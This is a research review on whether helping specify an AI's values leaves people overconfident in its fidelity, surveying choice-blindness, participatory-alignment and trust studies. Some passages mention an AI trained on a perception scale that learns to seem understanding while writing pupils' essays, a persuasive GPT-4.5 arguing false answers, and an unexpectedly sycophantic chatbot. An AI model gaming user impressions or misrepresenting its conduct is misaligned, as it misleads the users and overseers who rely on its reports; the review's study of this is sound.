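By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, though only seven thought it can have them. The 13 were giving an opinion about AI in general, and nobody asked them how often this AI would decide as they would, so the frequent differences between its answers and theirs don't show that they were overconfident. Yun, Su and Wang state that they studied perceived alignment and did not verify actual alignment.

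The study also had no comparison group. Everyone chatted with Day and read the AI's explanations, so we can't know how many would have been convinced without doing either. Participants became more confident during the study that AI could understand their values, but the chats, the explanations or two hours of attention from a researcher could each have caused this. Confidence can also rise without any feedback, as it did with the textbook passages.

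### When the AI's explanation is persuasive

The interviews also suggest why people may miss a mismatch. One man had rated a secure and stable country 5 out of 6 in importance. The AI answered 2 on his behalf because the subject had never come up in his chats. After reading its explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." But people can value their country's security without mentioning it to a chatbot.

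Another man had said being wealthy was important to him. The AI's assessment differed, partly because he had told Day about a cheap but good kebab. He laughed and called the reasoning forced. This inference and the earlier one were both weak, but only this one sounded silly, which may be why he rejected it.

Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* that several participants noticed, in the moment, that they were deferring to the AI. Some of the changes of mind may have been improvements, as with the woman who had misread the questions, but others may only have made a wrong account look right.

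### The same interview for two assistants

*CreativityBot* (Kelley and Riedl, 2025) describes an experiment that concerned marketing rather than values, but it is useful here because it had a comparison group. Kelley and Riedl analysed results from 173 Americans with work experience in marketing, design or product development. Participants took tests of personality, reasoning and creativity, then answered about ten questions from a chatbot about their experience and how they liked to work. Next, they used an AI assistant to help write a campaign for an imaginary company selling lab-grown meat. They were randomly assigned either an assistant that had summaries of their tests and interview or a generic one.

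People with the tailored assistant trusted it 0.35 points more on a five-point scale and were 0.38 points more confident that it could do the task on its own. Both groups had put in the same effort beforehand, so effort can't explain the difference. The tailored assistant helped people write better campaigns on average, so they had some reason to trust it more.

The people with the generic assistant were much like sham participants, since their interviews had no effect on it. If being interviewed were all that mattered, they should have trusted their assistant as much as the people with tailored assistants trusted theirs. But Kelley and Riedl had no group that skipped the interview, so their experiment could not have detected whether the interview raised trust in both assistants, with tailoring adding a little more.

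Tailoring helped people less the more skilled they were. Kelley and Riedl counted how many of 21 marketing skills each person seemed to have, and the average was about nine. By their estimates, the benefit disappears at around 12 skills, and the most skilled people wrote slightly worse campaigns with the tailored assistant. If those people also trusted it more, their extra trust was unwarranted, but Kelley and Riedl did not report trust by skill level.

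The researchers also excluded nearly a third of the people they recruited, including 43 who had used another AI tool. If people with the generic assistant were more likely to use another tool, the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

### Trust and similar values

People also tend to trust an AI more when they think it shares their values. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) asked 89 people to imagine rescuing a hostage with advice from five AI agents. Each person first completed a questionnaire that ranked ten values by importance to them. Each agent's advice appealed to a different pair of those values, from the person's top two down to the bottom two. For example, an agent for someone who prized security and independence advised them to hand the kidnapper to the police but let them choose the equipment.

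Participants trusted agents more when they saw them as similar to themselves. The rank correlation between perceived similarity and trust was 0.46, and similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. But participants rated the agents based on their third- and fourth-ranked values, and on their fifth and sixth, as more similar to themselves than the agent based on their top two.

Participants may have misjudged the agents, or they may have judged them better than the researchers did. A person who generally ranks independence above security could reasonably reverse the order when entering a building with traces of gunpowder. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that the setting changed some participants' priorities in this way, and that some saw different values in the advice than the researchers had intended. If the setting did change their priorities, an AI that relied on the questionnaire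 would have misjudged them as the researchers did.

The correlation doesn't prove that perceived similarity causes trust. Participants answered both sets of questions immediately after meeting each agent, so a good general impression could have raised both scores. But if perceived similarity does cause trust, helping to specify an AI's values could inflate users' confidence in it. A teacher who has explained her values to an AI homework assistant may assume that it now shares them, and so trust it more, before she has seen how it responds when a pupil asks it to write his essay.

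### Moral choices that change from day to day

Even a user who sees everything the assistant does has to compare it with her own verdict, which can vary. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in traits such as age-related benefit from the transplant, time on the waiting list and number of dependents. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Unknown to them, some pairs of patients appeared repeatedly, in a different order.

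In the larger study, 52 people answered enough questions to be included. They gave their own most common answer 86% to 88% of the time on three pairs that divided opinion, and at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. On the difficult pairs, they took longer when they departed from their usual choice. They also changed their answers more often when the researchers estimated, from their other choices, that they would give the two patients nearly equal priority.

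Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session's answers. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. Because each model learned from few examples, agreement was only 89% even for an imaginary person who followed fixed rules perfectly. The remaining gap suggests that people weren't applying the same priorities in every session. An assistant trained this way could therefore turn out somewhat different if the user answered the same questionnaire on a different day.

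### The best score a perfect model could get

Inconsistent answers limit how well any AI can score against them. Suppose a woman has a settled verdict on a question with two possible answers, and gives that verdict with probability *q* each time someone asks, independently of what she said before. If she answers twice, both answers match her settled verdict with probability *q*², and both depart from it with probability (1 − *q*)². Her two answers therefore agree with probability

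*a* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

Solving for *q*, on the assumption that she gives her settled verdict more often than not, gives

*q* = ½(1 + √(2*a* − 1)).

If a user's repeated answers to the same question agree 82% of the time, *q*, the probability that any one answer matches her settled verdict, is 0.90. An AI that always chose her settled verdict would match only 90% of her answers, and her own lapses would account for the other 10%.

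The same problem lowers the score of an imperfect AI. The table's last column gives the expected score of an AI that chooses her settled verdict in 80% of cases, assuming its mistakes are unrelated to her lapses.

| Agreement between two of her answers | Best possible score (*q*) | Score of an AI that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99% | 79% |
| 82% | 90% | 74% |
| 77% | 87% | 72% |
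| 68% | 80% | 68% |

The third row is close to the difficult kidney cases. Boerstler and colleagues reported how often people gave their usual answer, so their 86% to 88% is already an estimate of *q*.

The formula can make the best possible score look too high. Suppose the woman always gives the same answers on the easy half of a test and wavers only on the hard half. Overall agreement of 82% then means 64% agreement on the hard half, where *q* is about 0.76. Her average *q* over the whole test is 0.88, but the formula gives 0.90. Memory also makes people look more consistent than they are, since someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it.

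Researchers who ignore this noise will overestimate overconfidence. If a user correctly believes that an AI always reaches her settled verdict, she will seem overconfident by ten percentage points when *q* is 0.90. They will also underestimate the benefits of participation, because the noise multiplies any difference in fidelity by 2*q* − 1, which is 0.8 here. In the invented example of the hour-long conversation about values, the real improvement of 0.06 would appear as 0.048, while the rise in confidence would stay at 0.20.

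Asking a person the same question several times helps identify their settled verdict. If each answer has a probability *q* of 0.90 of matching that verdict, the majority of three independent answers will match it 97% of the time. But repetition can't help when the person has no settled verdict. Some people in the kidney study split their answers to a difficult pair of patients evenly, and an AI that chose either patient would be neither faithful nor unfaithful to them.

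### Defending answers one never gave

A user may also fail to notice when someone attributes the wrong values to her. In a related failure that psychologists call *choice blindness*, people don't notice that they have received something other than what they chose. In the first major experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, but a card trick sometimes left them holding the other photograph when they explained their choice. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, they missed 87% of the swaps at the time.

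Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, while others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. Participants then read three of their answers aloud and explained them.

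The researchers had stuck a slip of paper over part of the first page. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip came off, revealing new wording for two of the statements they would discuss. For example, "forbidden" had become "permitted", so a person who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared to strongly support it.

Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of their two. Independent raters who didn't know which answers had been reversed read transcripts of the explanations and found that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. Participants noticed more often when they had given a stronger rating, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely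 to notice than anyone else.

When a company asks a user to confirm a summary of her values, it relies on her to catch mistakes. These results suggest that she may approve a summary that is the opposite of what she told the company, and even explain why it is right. Her approval would then make everyone, including her, more confident in the assistant without making it more faithful to her values.

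A nurse may do better than the people in the park. They were looking at their own pen marks on a form they had no reason to distrust, whereas most people know that an AI can misunderstand them. Politically active participants also noticed more reversed answers on current issues than on general principles, so a nurse might quickly spot a mistake about patient confidentiality, which she handles daily. But she may be less careful with a summary that mostly sounds right, like the man who changed his mind about national security.

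Hall and colleagues also suggest that some of the reversed opinions might have lasted if they hadn't revealed the trick afterwards. Even ordinary choices may change people's views a little. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* notes that people often come to like an option more after choosing it, though researchers dispute the finding. If the finding holds, someone who ranks an AI's answers may finish with slightly different values from those she started with. Measuring the AI's fidelity against her earlier answers would then give a different result from measuring it against her later ones, and it isn't obvious which answers should count as her considered view.

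### Measuring whether people feel understood

People's verdicts are hard to determine, so it would be convenient if researchers could simply ask users whether an AI shares their values. Until recently, most researchers who asked wrote their own questions. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Perceived Value Alignment Scale to give them a common set.

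The questionnaire began as 1,429 items from earlier research. Removing duplicates and irrelevant items left 274, which seven experts rated. About 600 people then used the best 106 to judge an AI in one of six scenarios, including a self-driving car, a travel assistant and a medical robot that enforced health goals against its user's wishes. Statistical analysis of their answers and a further test on a new sample reduced the list to 13 items.

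The 13 items form two groups. Eight measure whether the AI seems to understand the user, such as "can put itself in my shoes". The other five measure whether its actions fit what the user wants, and are all worded as failures, such as "led me away from what I wanted". People can score an AI differently on the two, for example if it listens sympathetically but then books the wrong hotel.

Hegemann and colleagues checked that the scale responds to real differences by comparing 658 people's ratings of good and bad versions of two AI systems. One pair of videos showed a self-driving car turning left either carefully or dangerously. In the other comparison, a travel assistant planned a budget trip to London, but the bad version chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The better versions scored 0.81 and 0.96 standard deviations higher for their actions, which are large differences, but only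 0.24 and 0.45 higher for understanding. People noticed the mistakes but were less inclined to conclude that the AI didn't understand.

Scores on the two parts also correlated with trust in the AI, at 0.64 and 0.60. They were only weakly related to how much people liked technology in general, so the scale isn't just measuring that.

These tests are good evidence that the scale measures a perception consistently. They don't show that the perception is accurate, because participants watched or read about an AI dealing with someone else, and the researchers never compared its choices with what each participant would have decided. A dangerous left turn is also much easier to spot than a slightly wrong view of when to reveal a secret.

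The scale can't replace a measure of fidelity, even when people answer it about their own assistant. Its scores run from 1 to 5, and Hegemann and colleagues advise using them only to compare systems, conditions or points in time. More importantly, participation could raise the score without improving fidelity. A user who has spent an hour explaining her values might agree that the assistant "knows why I prefer a certain action" even if the developer had discarded her answers. This would make the scale useful in a sham experiment, as long as researchers treated it as a measure of what users believe.

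Hegemann and colleagues also propose using the scale to train AI systems, but warn that a system trained to raise its score may learn to appear understanding instead of becoming so. They recommend combining the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression. A homework assistant trained on the scale alone might learn to tell a teacher that it respects her wish for pupils to think for themselves, while still writing their essays for them.

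## What participatory AI projects have measured

A company that has consulted 1,000 people about its chatbot can easily ask them whether the process was fair. It is harder to find out whether the process left them overconfident, because the company would have to measure both their confidence and the chatbot's fidelity to the values they helped specify.

Since 2019, researchers have run several projects in which people helped decide how an AI should behave. Some asked participants what they thought of the process, and others tested the resulting AI. None compared how faithful a participant thought the AI was to her values with how faithful it actually was, so the projects don't show whether taking part makes people overconfident in the AI's fidelity. But they do show how much people's answers can be altered before an AI learns from them, and in one project people overrated how fully they had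 explained themselves.

### Deciding who gets donated food

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how people connected with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, helped to design an algorithm that would recommend who should receive donated food. The charity's volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and other donors to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Its staff had chosen the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

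The 23 participants (counting a couple who took part together as one) were staff, volunteers, food donors and employees of the recipient organisations. The people who eat the food did not take part, so employees who knew them represented their interests.

Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in, for example, local poverty and distance from the donor. The researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rules that set, for example, how much weight poverty should have. Those who did later saw example decisions from the trained model and from their own rules, and picked the one that represented them better.

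For each donation, all the personal models rank the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings with a Borda count. With *m* recipients, a model gives *m* − *k* points to the one it ranks in place *k*, and the recipient with the most points comes first. Suppose one volunteer's model ranks three food pantries in the order A, B, C, and another's ranks them B, C, A. Pantry A gets 2 points, B gets 3 and C gets 1, so the algorithm recommends B, although the first volunteer's model correctly predicted that she would choose A.

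Participants felt confident that their own models represented their beliefs. They also trusted the shared algorithm and thought it was fair. When the researchers ran it on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient.

That is a good result for the charity, but it doesn't show that participants knew how closely the algorithm matched them. A volunteer can be right that her own model represents her views without knowing how often the other models outvote it. The test on past donations measured where the food went and how far it travelled, not how often the algorithm would make the same choice she would.

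The study also had no group who judged the algorithm without having helped build it. Participants may have trusted it because it was good, or because they had spent months discussing it with the researchers. Only 15 of the 23 completed all the individual sessions. Lee and colleagues say the others left because their schedules or jobs changed, which makes it less likely, but still possible, that the sceptics dropped out.

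### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

The charity's algorithm makes one kind of decision, so participants could train it by making that decision themselves. Later projects involved chatbots, which answer questions about almost anything, and asked people for general principles instead. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. They believe it produced the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

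The 1,002 participants roughly represented American adults by age, gender, income and region, although the researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants knew the exercise would produce rules for training a chatbot. They voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own after voting on 30.

Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and proposals they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they rejected a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because training it on a principle would not give it the means to do so. A participant who had wanted that rule might reasonably have preferred to be told that it was impossible.

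The next step was to choose which statements to use. The researchers divided participants into two groups by their voting patterns and gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus":

consensus = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees).

Multiplying the shares prevents a large group from imposing a principle that a smaller one rejects. It also sets a demanding standard. The lowest qualifying score was about 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would narrowly miss, with a score of 0.72.

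The researchers, not the public, chose that threshold. They kept 95 distinct ideas to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, because they thought training was more likely to succeed if the two documents were similar in length and density. They acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

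A nurse who proposed that the AI should always be honest could find her principle in the final document and still not know what the model would do when honesty conflicted with kindness. Recognising her own words might make her more confident in the model's fidelity without giving her any information about the cases she cares about most.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's principles and the other Anthropic's. The public constitution shared about half its concepts with Anthropic's but put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes and performed about as well as the other on language and maths. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the model trained on Anthropic's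 constitution refused to answer.

However, the public's model was slightly worse at reflecting the public's political opinions. On a test based on opinion surveys, it scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the other model for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think the model scored lower because it more often declined to take a side, which participants had in effect asked for by supporting impartiality. If so, it scored lower because it followed their principles. Someone measuring fidelity has to decide whether people want a chatbot to share their opinions or to keep out of politics, and the same person may want different things on different subjects.

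Huang and colleagues report that they had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. They hired other people to compare the two models' answers and left the question of how users would perceive the models to future research. The experiment shows that public input can change an AI, but it did not test whether the people who gave the input could tell how much the AI had changed.

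According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any specific principle in it. The experiment used Claude's constitution at the time as its comparison, and Anthropic introduced a new one in 2026.

### The same ratings can produce different models

Participants can read a constitution if the company publishes it, but they are much less likely to learn how engineers dealt with disagreement in their ratings, which can change the result considerably. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this effect in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI answers to prompts about gender, scoring toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities from 1 to 5. The researchers told them that the ratings would help train future models.

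Most of the 1,761 answers had about three raters, who gave different scores in roughly 85% of cases. The researchers processed the toxicity ratings in five ways and fine-tuned seven language models on each version. The table shows how each method would treat an answer that three people rated 2, 2 and 5, and how much it changed the models' average toxicity score compared with no fine-tuning.

| Method | What remains of ratings of 2, 2 and 5 | Change in toxicity |
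|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 2, 2 and 5 | −0.242 |
| Take the average | 3 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority view | 2 | −0.158 |
| Use the first person's rating | 2 or 5 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | Nothing | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The choice of method also mattered more than whose ratings the researchers used, at least for gender. Toxicity was 0.084 lower with every rating kept than with majority voting, and 0.035 lower in models trained on women's ratings than in those trained on men's.

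The poor result for unanimous ratings may reflect a lack of data, since people rarely all agreed. Lack of data is a weaker explanation for majority voting's poor result, because averaging also reduced each answer to a single rating and did nearly as well as keeping them all. Majority voting more likely did poorly because it discards the rating of the one person who found an answer very offensive.

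A less toxic model is not necessarily more faithful. If two of three people see nothing wrong with a joke, a model that avoids such jokes may be less faithful to most of them. The toxicity scores also came from another AI, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. But the experiment shows that people learn little about the resulting model by participating. Raters would have read the same answers and clicked the same buttons whichever method the researchers used, so they could not have known from taking part which model to expect.

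The reduction in toxicity also depended on the rating scale. It was 0.242 with five-point ratings, but 0.198 when Ali and colleagues reduced the ratings to a choice between toxic and not toxic. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers also give users only two options.

### Interviews that end in a summary

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) criticised the public constitution for a different reason. They thought statements such as "The AI should be fun" were too vague to guide a chatbot, and that people who voted for the same statement might mean different things by it. Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, starts by interviewing people about a particular case.

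The participants were 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT, such as what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they would pay attention to in answering, and summarised their responses on a "values card" that they could edit until they were satisfied. About 97% of participants got a card.

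Participants also read short stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a network of 85 values called the moral graph, in which a link means that most people thought one value wiser than another in a given context. The whole exercise typically took 15 minutes.

Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. The researchers also showed them where their value sat in the graph, alongside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought the position was fair. This supports the view that participation makes people more willing to accept the result, because participants accepted a ranking that often placed somebody else's value above their own. But the researchers hadn't trained a model on the graph, so participants weren't judging whether an AI would follow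 their values.

Unlike most projects of this kind, this one had comparison groups. Two further samples of 300 Americans voted on statements using Polis, the platform used for the public constitution. One group considered general rules for a chatbot, and the other the abortion question. People who had been through the interview gave higher ratings on every question the researchers thought relevant to legitimacy, such as whether they trusted the process. The result favours interviews over voting, but it can't show how participants differ from people who were never asked, because everyone took part in one or the other.

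The interview may also have raised ratings without representing people better. Participants had just approved a personal summary of their values, and people sometimes approve summaries that are wrong, as the Swedish experiment with reversed moral opinions showed. One woman first said that the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. The instructions on her card, titled "Religious Adherence", were for ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. This is compatible with her faith, but it could lead the chatbot to support an abortion for a girl whose church permits it. She might have approved the card without expecting that.

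Klingefjord and colleagues would say the interview found the value behind a slogan, and they may be right. They found no sign that people whose first answers were more ideological felt less well represented by their cards. But someone would have to show the woman what a chatbot following her card would say to several different girls to decide between the two interpretations. The stories raise a similar problem, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know by how much.

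The counting method mattered here too. Women who said they had considered or had an abortion most often expressed a value that the researchers named "Informed Autonomy". As more participants joined, this value rose to the top under PageRank, a web search method that gives more weight to endorsements from highly ranked values, but slipped slightly under a simple vote count. The researchers prefer PageRank because they think it brings out relevant experience, but participants who expected every vote to count equally might not prefer it.

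### Predicting people's answers to new cases

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) is the project that came closest to measuring overconfidence, though that was not its aim. It tested whether an AI learns more about people by asking them questions than by reading their own descriptions of what they want. Each of 388 people had up to five minutes to explain their preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like.

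Some participants described their preferences in writing, while others answered GPT-4's questions, which were open-ended, yes-or-no or about specific examples. In the task about articles, two more groups labelled existing examples. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict those judgments from their earlier responses. This tests fidelity, although GPT-4 gave a probability for each answer instead of choosing one.

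GPT-4 generally predicted people's answers better after questioning them than with no information, although for email addresses only one of the three styles of question made a statistically significant difference. Questions also tended to work better than having people write descriptions, but in the task about stealing bread the groups were too small to confirm this. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

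For email addresses, the written descriptions seemed to make GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. This may have been chance, but some people had clearly misdescribed their preferences. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted one that ended in .edu, so an AI that followed the instruction would have been less faithful to this person than one that ignored it.

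Li and colleagues also asked people to rate how well their input covered their preferences, before and after seeing the new cases. The table gives the average ratings, out of 7, for people who wrote descriptions.

| Subject | Before seeing the new cases | After judging them |
|---|---|---|
| Online articles | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Stealing bread | 5.4 | 4.8 |

The researchers conclude that people had overestimated how much their descriptions covered. Participants lowered their ratings after judging the new cases, without having to see GPT-4 make any mistakes. A teacher who writes rules for a homework assistant may likewise think the rules are complete until someone asks about a pupil with dyslexia.

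This only weakly supports the inflation view. People were rating their own descriptions, and someone who thinks her description is incomplete may still expect an AI to guess the rest. Also, the first question was about people's preferences on the subject in general, while the second was about the issues raised by the new cases. The researchers had written the cases about bread themselves, and unusual cases could lower the rating of even a description that covered ordinary situations well.

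More importantly, nobody rated anything before writing. Writing a description may have made people overconfident, or they may have already believed that their preferences were easy to explain. They might even have been more confident before they tried. The study would have needed an earlier rating, or a group that wrote nothing, to tell these possibilities apart.

The experiment did provide some evidence against another concern, that an interview may change the values it is meant to record. People who had answered GPT-4's questions gave much the same verdicts on the new cases as people who had written descriptions without its help. However, five minutes of questions about bread may be too little to change anyone's mind, and the questions were not designed to persuade.

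Later studies have tended to measure one side or the other: Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured fidelity, while *AI and My Values* recorded people's impressions.

### Recent consultations and workshops

In its 2025 collective alignment project, OpenAI compared participants' rankings of possible answers with its Model Spec and made some changes to the spec where the two disagreed. This checked fidelity only in a limited sense, because it mainly concerned the written rules, which ChatGPT does not always follow.

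OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, so a proposal it adopted in 2025 may no longer be in the current version. A participant who remembers that her group won an argument would have to check whether the rule is still in the new text. If it has gone and she doesn't check, she will go on trusting the chatbot to follow it.

In 2026, Arzberger and colleagues asked people how they would like to correct an AI while using it. They recruited 12 researchers from several disciplines through their own academic networks. Each participant kept a diary of occasions when a chatbot's answer didn't fit the situation, then joined one of four workshops that lasted about three hours.

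The diaries contained few complaints about values as such. People wrote about invented sources, overconfident answers and time wasted on repeated prompts. One had asked about movements against slavery and received mostly American material. In the workshops, they traced these irritations to values such as research integrity and sketched controls that might help. One proposed a world map showing the geographic origins of an answer, and another wanted a daily limit on use. Some preferred to stop using the AI for certain purposes.

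These accounts are weak evidence for the argument that correcting an AI makes its errors stand out, because the researchers had asked people to record errors. The workshops were meant to generate ideas. Nobody built the controls, estimated how often the chatbot would match their wishes or tested whether it did.

Participants also struggled to link a bad answer to a value, and a value to a control that could protect it. Someone who finds it hard to say what a slider should do may also find it hard to tell whether it is working. Arzberger and colleagues warn that controls risk becoming "performative rather than effective" unless developers connect them to the model's behaviour, which would extend participation-washing to the chat interface.

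### Confidence and fidelity in the same people

Only Li and colleagues collected something like both measures from the same people. Participants rated how well their input covered their preferences, and the researchers scored GPT-4's predictions against the participants' verdicts. But they reported the two results separately, and a rating of 5.3 out of 7 can't be compared directly with the accuracy of a prediction. Matching the results for each participant could have shown whether GPT-4 was better at predicting the people who gave higher ratings, but not how many people were overconfident about the AI.

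None of the projects asked participants and non-participants the same questions about the same finished AI. Those that made comparisons usually compared two models or two ways of taking part. In the table, "acceptance" includes satisfaction and judgements of fairness.

| Project | Acceptance | Confidence | Fidelity | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: 23 people connected with a food charity | Trust in the shared algorithm and its fairness | Whether their own model represented them | Tested the shared algorithm on equity and efficiency instead | Human dispatchers |
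| Huang and colleagues: 1,002 US adults | Other people rated the models' answers | Not measured | No direct measure; tested bias, ability and political opinions | A model trained on Anthropic's principles |
| Klingefjord and colleagues: 500 US adults | Whether the process represented them and ranked their value fairly | Not measured for an AI | No model trained | Two groups of 300 who voted on statements |
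| Li and colleagues: 388 people | How demanding the task was | How well their input covered their preferences | Predictions of their verdicts on new cases | Several ways of giving input |
| OpenAI's collective alignment project: about 1,000 people | Not the main measure | Not the main measure | Agreement between their rankings and the Model Spec | None with non-participants |
| Ali and colleagues: 1,095 people in the US and Germany | Not measured | Not measured | Tested toxicity and emotional awareness instead | Models trained on differently processed ratings |
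| Arzberger and colleagues: 12 researchers | Experiences of poor answers | Not measured | No system built | None |

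## Designs that earn acceptance without false confidence

A company that consults its users could show them how their estimates of the AI's fidelity compare with the real figure. It could also tell them what happened to their input and let them object when the AI goes wrong. They would then have good reasons to accept the AI and a realistic idea of how far to trust it.

The table lists seven designs that could help. Researchers have tested parts of several, mostly on factual questions, but none of the studies below tested whether these designs reduce overconfidence caused by participation.

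| Design | Error it addresses | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the AI on held-out cases | Judging fidelity by feeling | Parts tested, mostly on factual questions |
| Blind comparison with another AI | Favouring an AI because one helped to shape it | Tested in research with 20 people; proposed for products |
| Reporting what changed | Overrating one's influence | Tested for government decisions; proposed for AI |
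| Showing where the AI is unsure | Trusting every answer equally | Tested for medical images; proposed for values |
| Judges who did not take part | Attachment to one's own work | Proposed |
| A way to object and revise | Treating old answers as permanent consent | Parts tested, for forecasts |
| Freedom for an agent that depends on its test results | Handing over too much too soon | Proposed |

### Testing the AI on new cases

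Suppose a nurse has finished a 15-minute interview with an assistant about her values. The company then gives her 20 situations that the interview didn't cover, such as a daughter asking for her father's test results. She writes down what she would do in each and predicts how many of her answers the assistant will match. She sees the assistant's answers only after making her prediction. If she predicted 18 matches and gets 13, she was overconfident by 25 percentage points on this test.

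She has to commit to her verdicts first because the assistant might otherwise change her mind. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss science and logic questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first experiment, the last question was one the student had felt unsure about, and the AI persuaded 79% of the 123 students. It was no less persuasive when its answer was false.

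The same research gives the best evidence that people need feedback. Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation later sided 67% of the time with an assistant that had always been right, and 21% of the time with one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so students could not tell which assistant deserved their trust.

Questions about values have no answer key, so the nurse's own verdicts have to serve as one. People seem able to use their verdicts this way. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports an experiment in which 286 people sorted 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive, then saw an AI's labels for the same tweets. The AI was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, depending on the group. People trusted the more accurate versions more. Everyone sorted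 the tweets first, so the study doesn't show how much that step helped. The tweets were also clear cases on which earlier raters had all agreed.

The written prediction makes overconfidence visible, which people who specify an AI may well need. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predict its character. The participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than it was.

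That looks like the overconfidence the inflation view predicts, but the study had no comparison group that judged a chatbot without writing its instructions. The researchers also measured the "actual" traits from activity inside a small language model instead of from its answers. Converting people's ratings to the same scale may have exaggerated the errors.

Asking the nurse whether she trusts the assistant would be a poor substitute for the test. In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), people who trusted a system more were worse at predicting what it would do. Asking her to predict the score would be more informative. Honeycutt and colleagues used people's estimates of accuracy as an indirect measure of trust.

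Even clear results may not change the nurse's mind. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) warns that corrective feedback can repeatedly fail to change what people say they believe about an AI, and suggests trying running totals and prompts to reflect. She might learn more from a running total such as "13 out of 20" than from 20 separate ticks and crosses.

The main drawback is the time it takes her. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which making people think before seeing an AI's output reduced their overreliance, but they also found the system less useful. In its own study of software for reviewing research, 22 of 63 people said after a short trial that they would accept AI summaries without further checks. Many users would probably skip a 20-case test too.

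### How much a short test can tell

A score from 20 cases is much less precise than it looks. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. If the AI matches a share *s* of *n* cases, one standard formula (the Wilson interval) is

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

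For 16 matches in 20, this gives (0.896 ± 0.200)/1.192, or about 58% to 92%. For 80 in 100, the interval is about 71% to 87%. Even for 320 in 400, the interval is 76% to 84%.

Testing an AI on 20 cases may make a nurse overconfident in it if she sees only that it agreed with her "80%" of the time. It would be safer to show her the range, or a sentence such as "It probably agrees with you in 12 to 18 cases out of 20."

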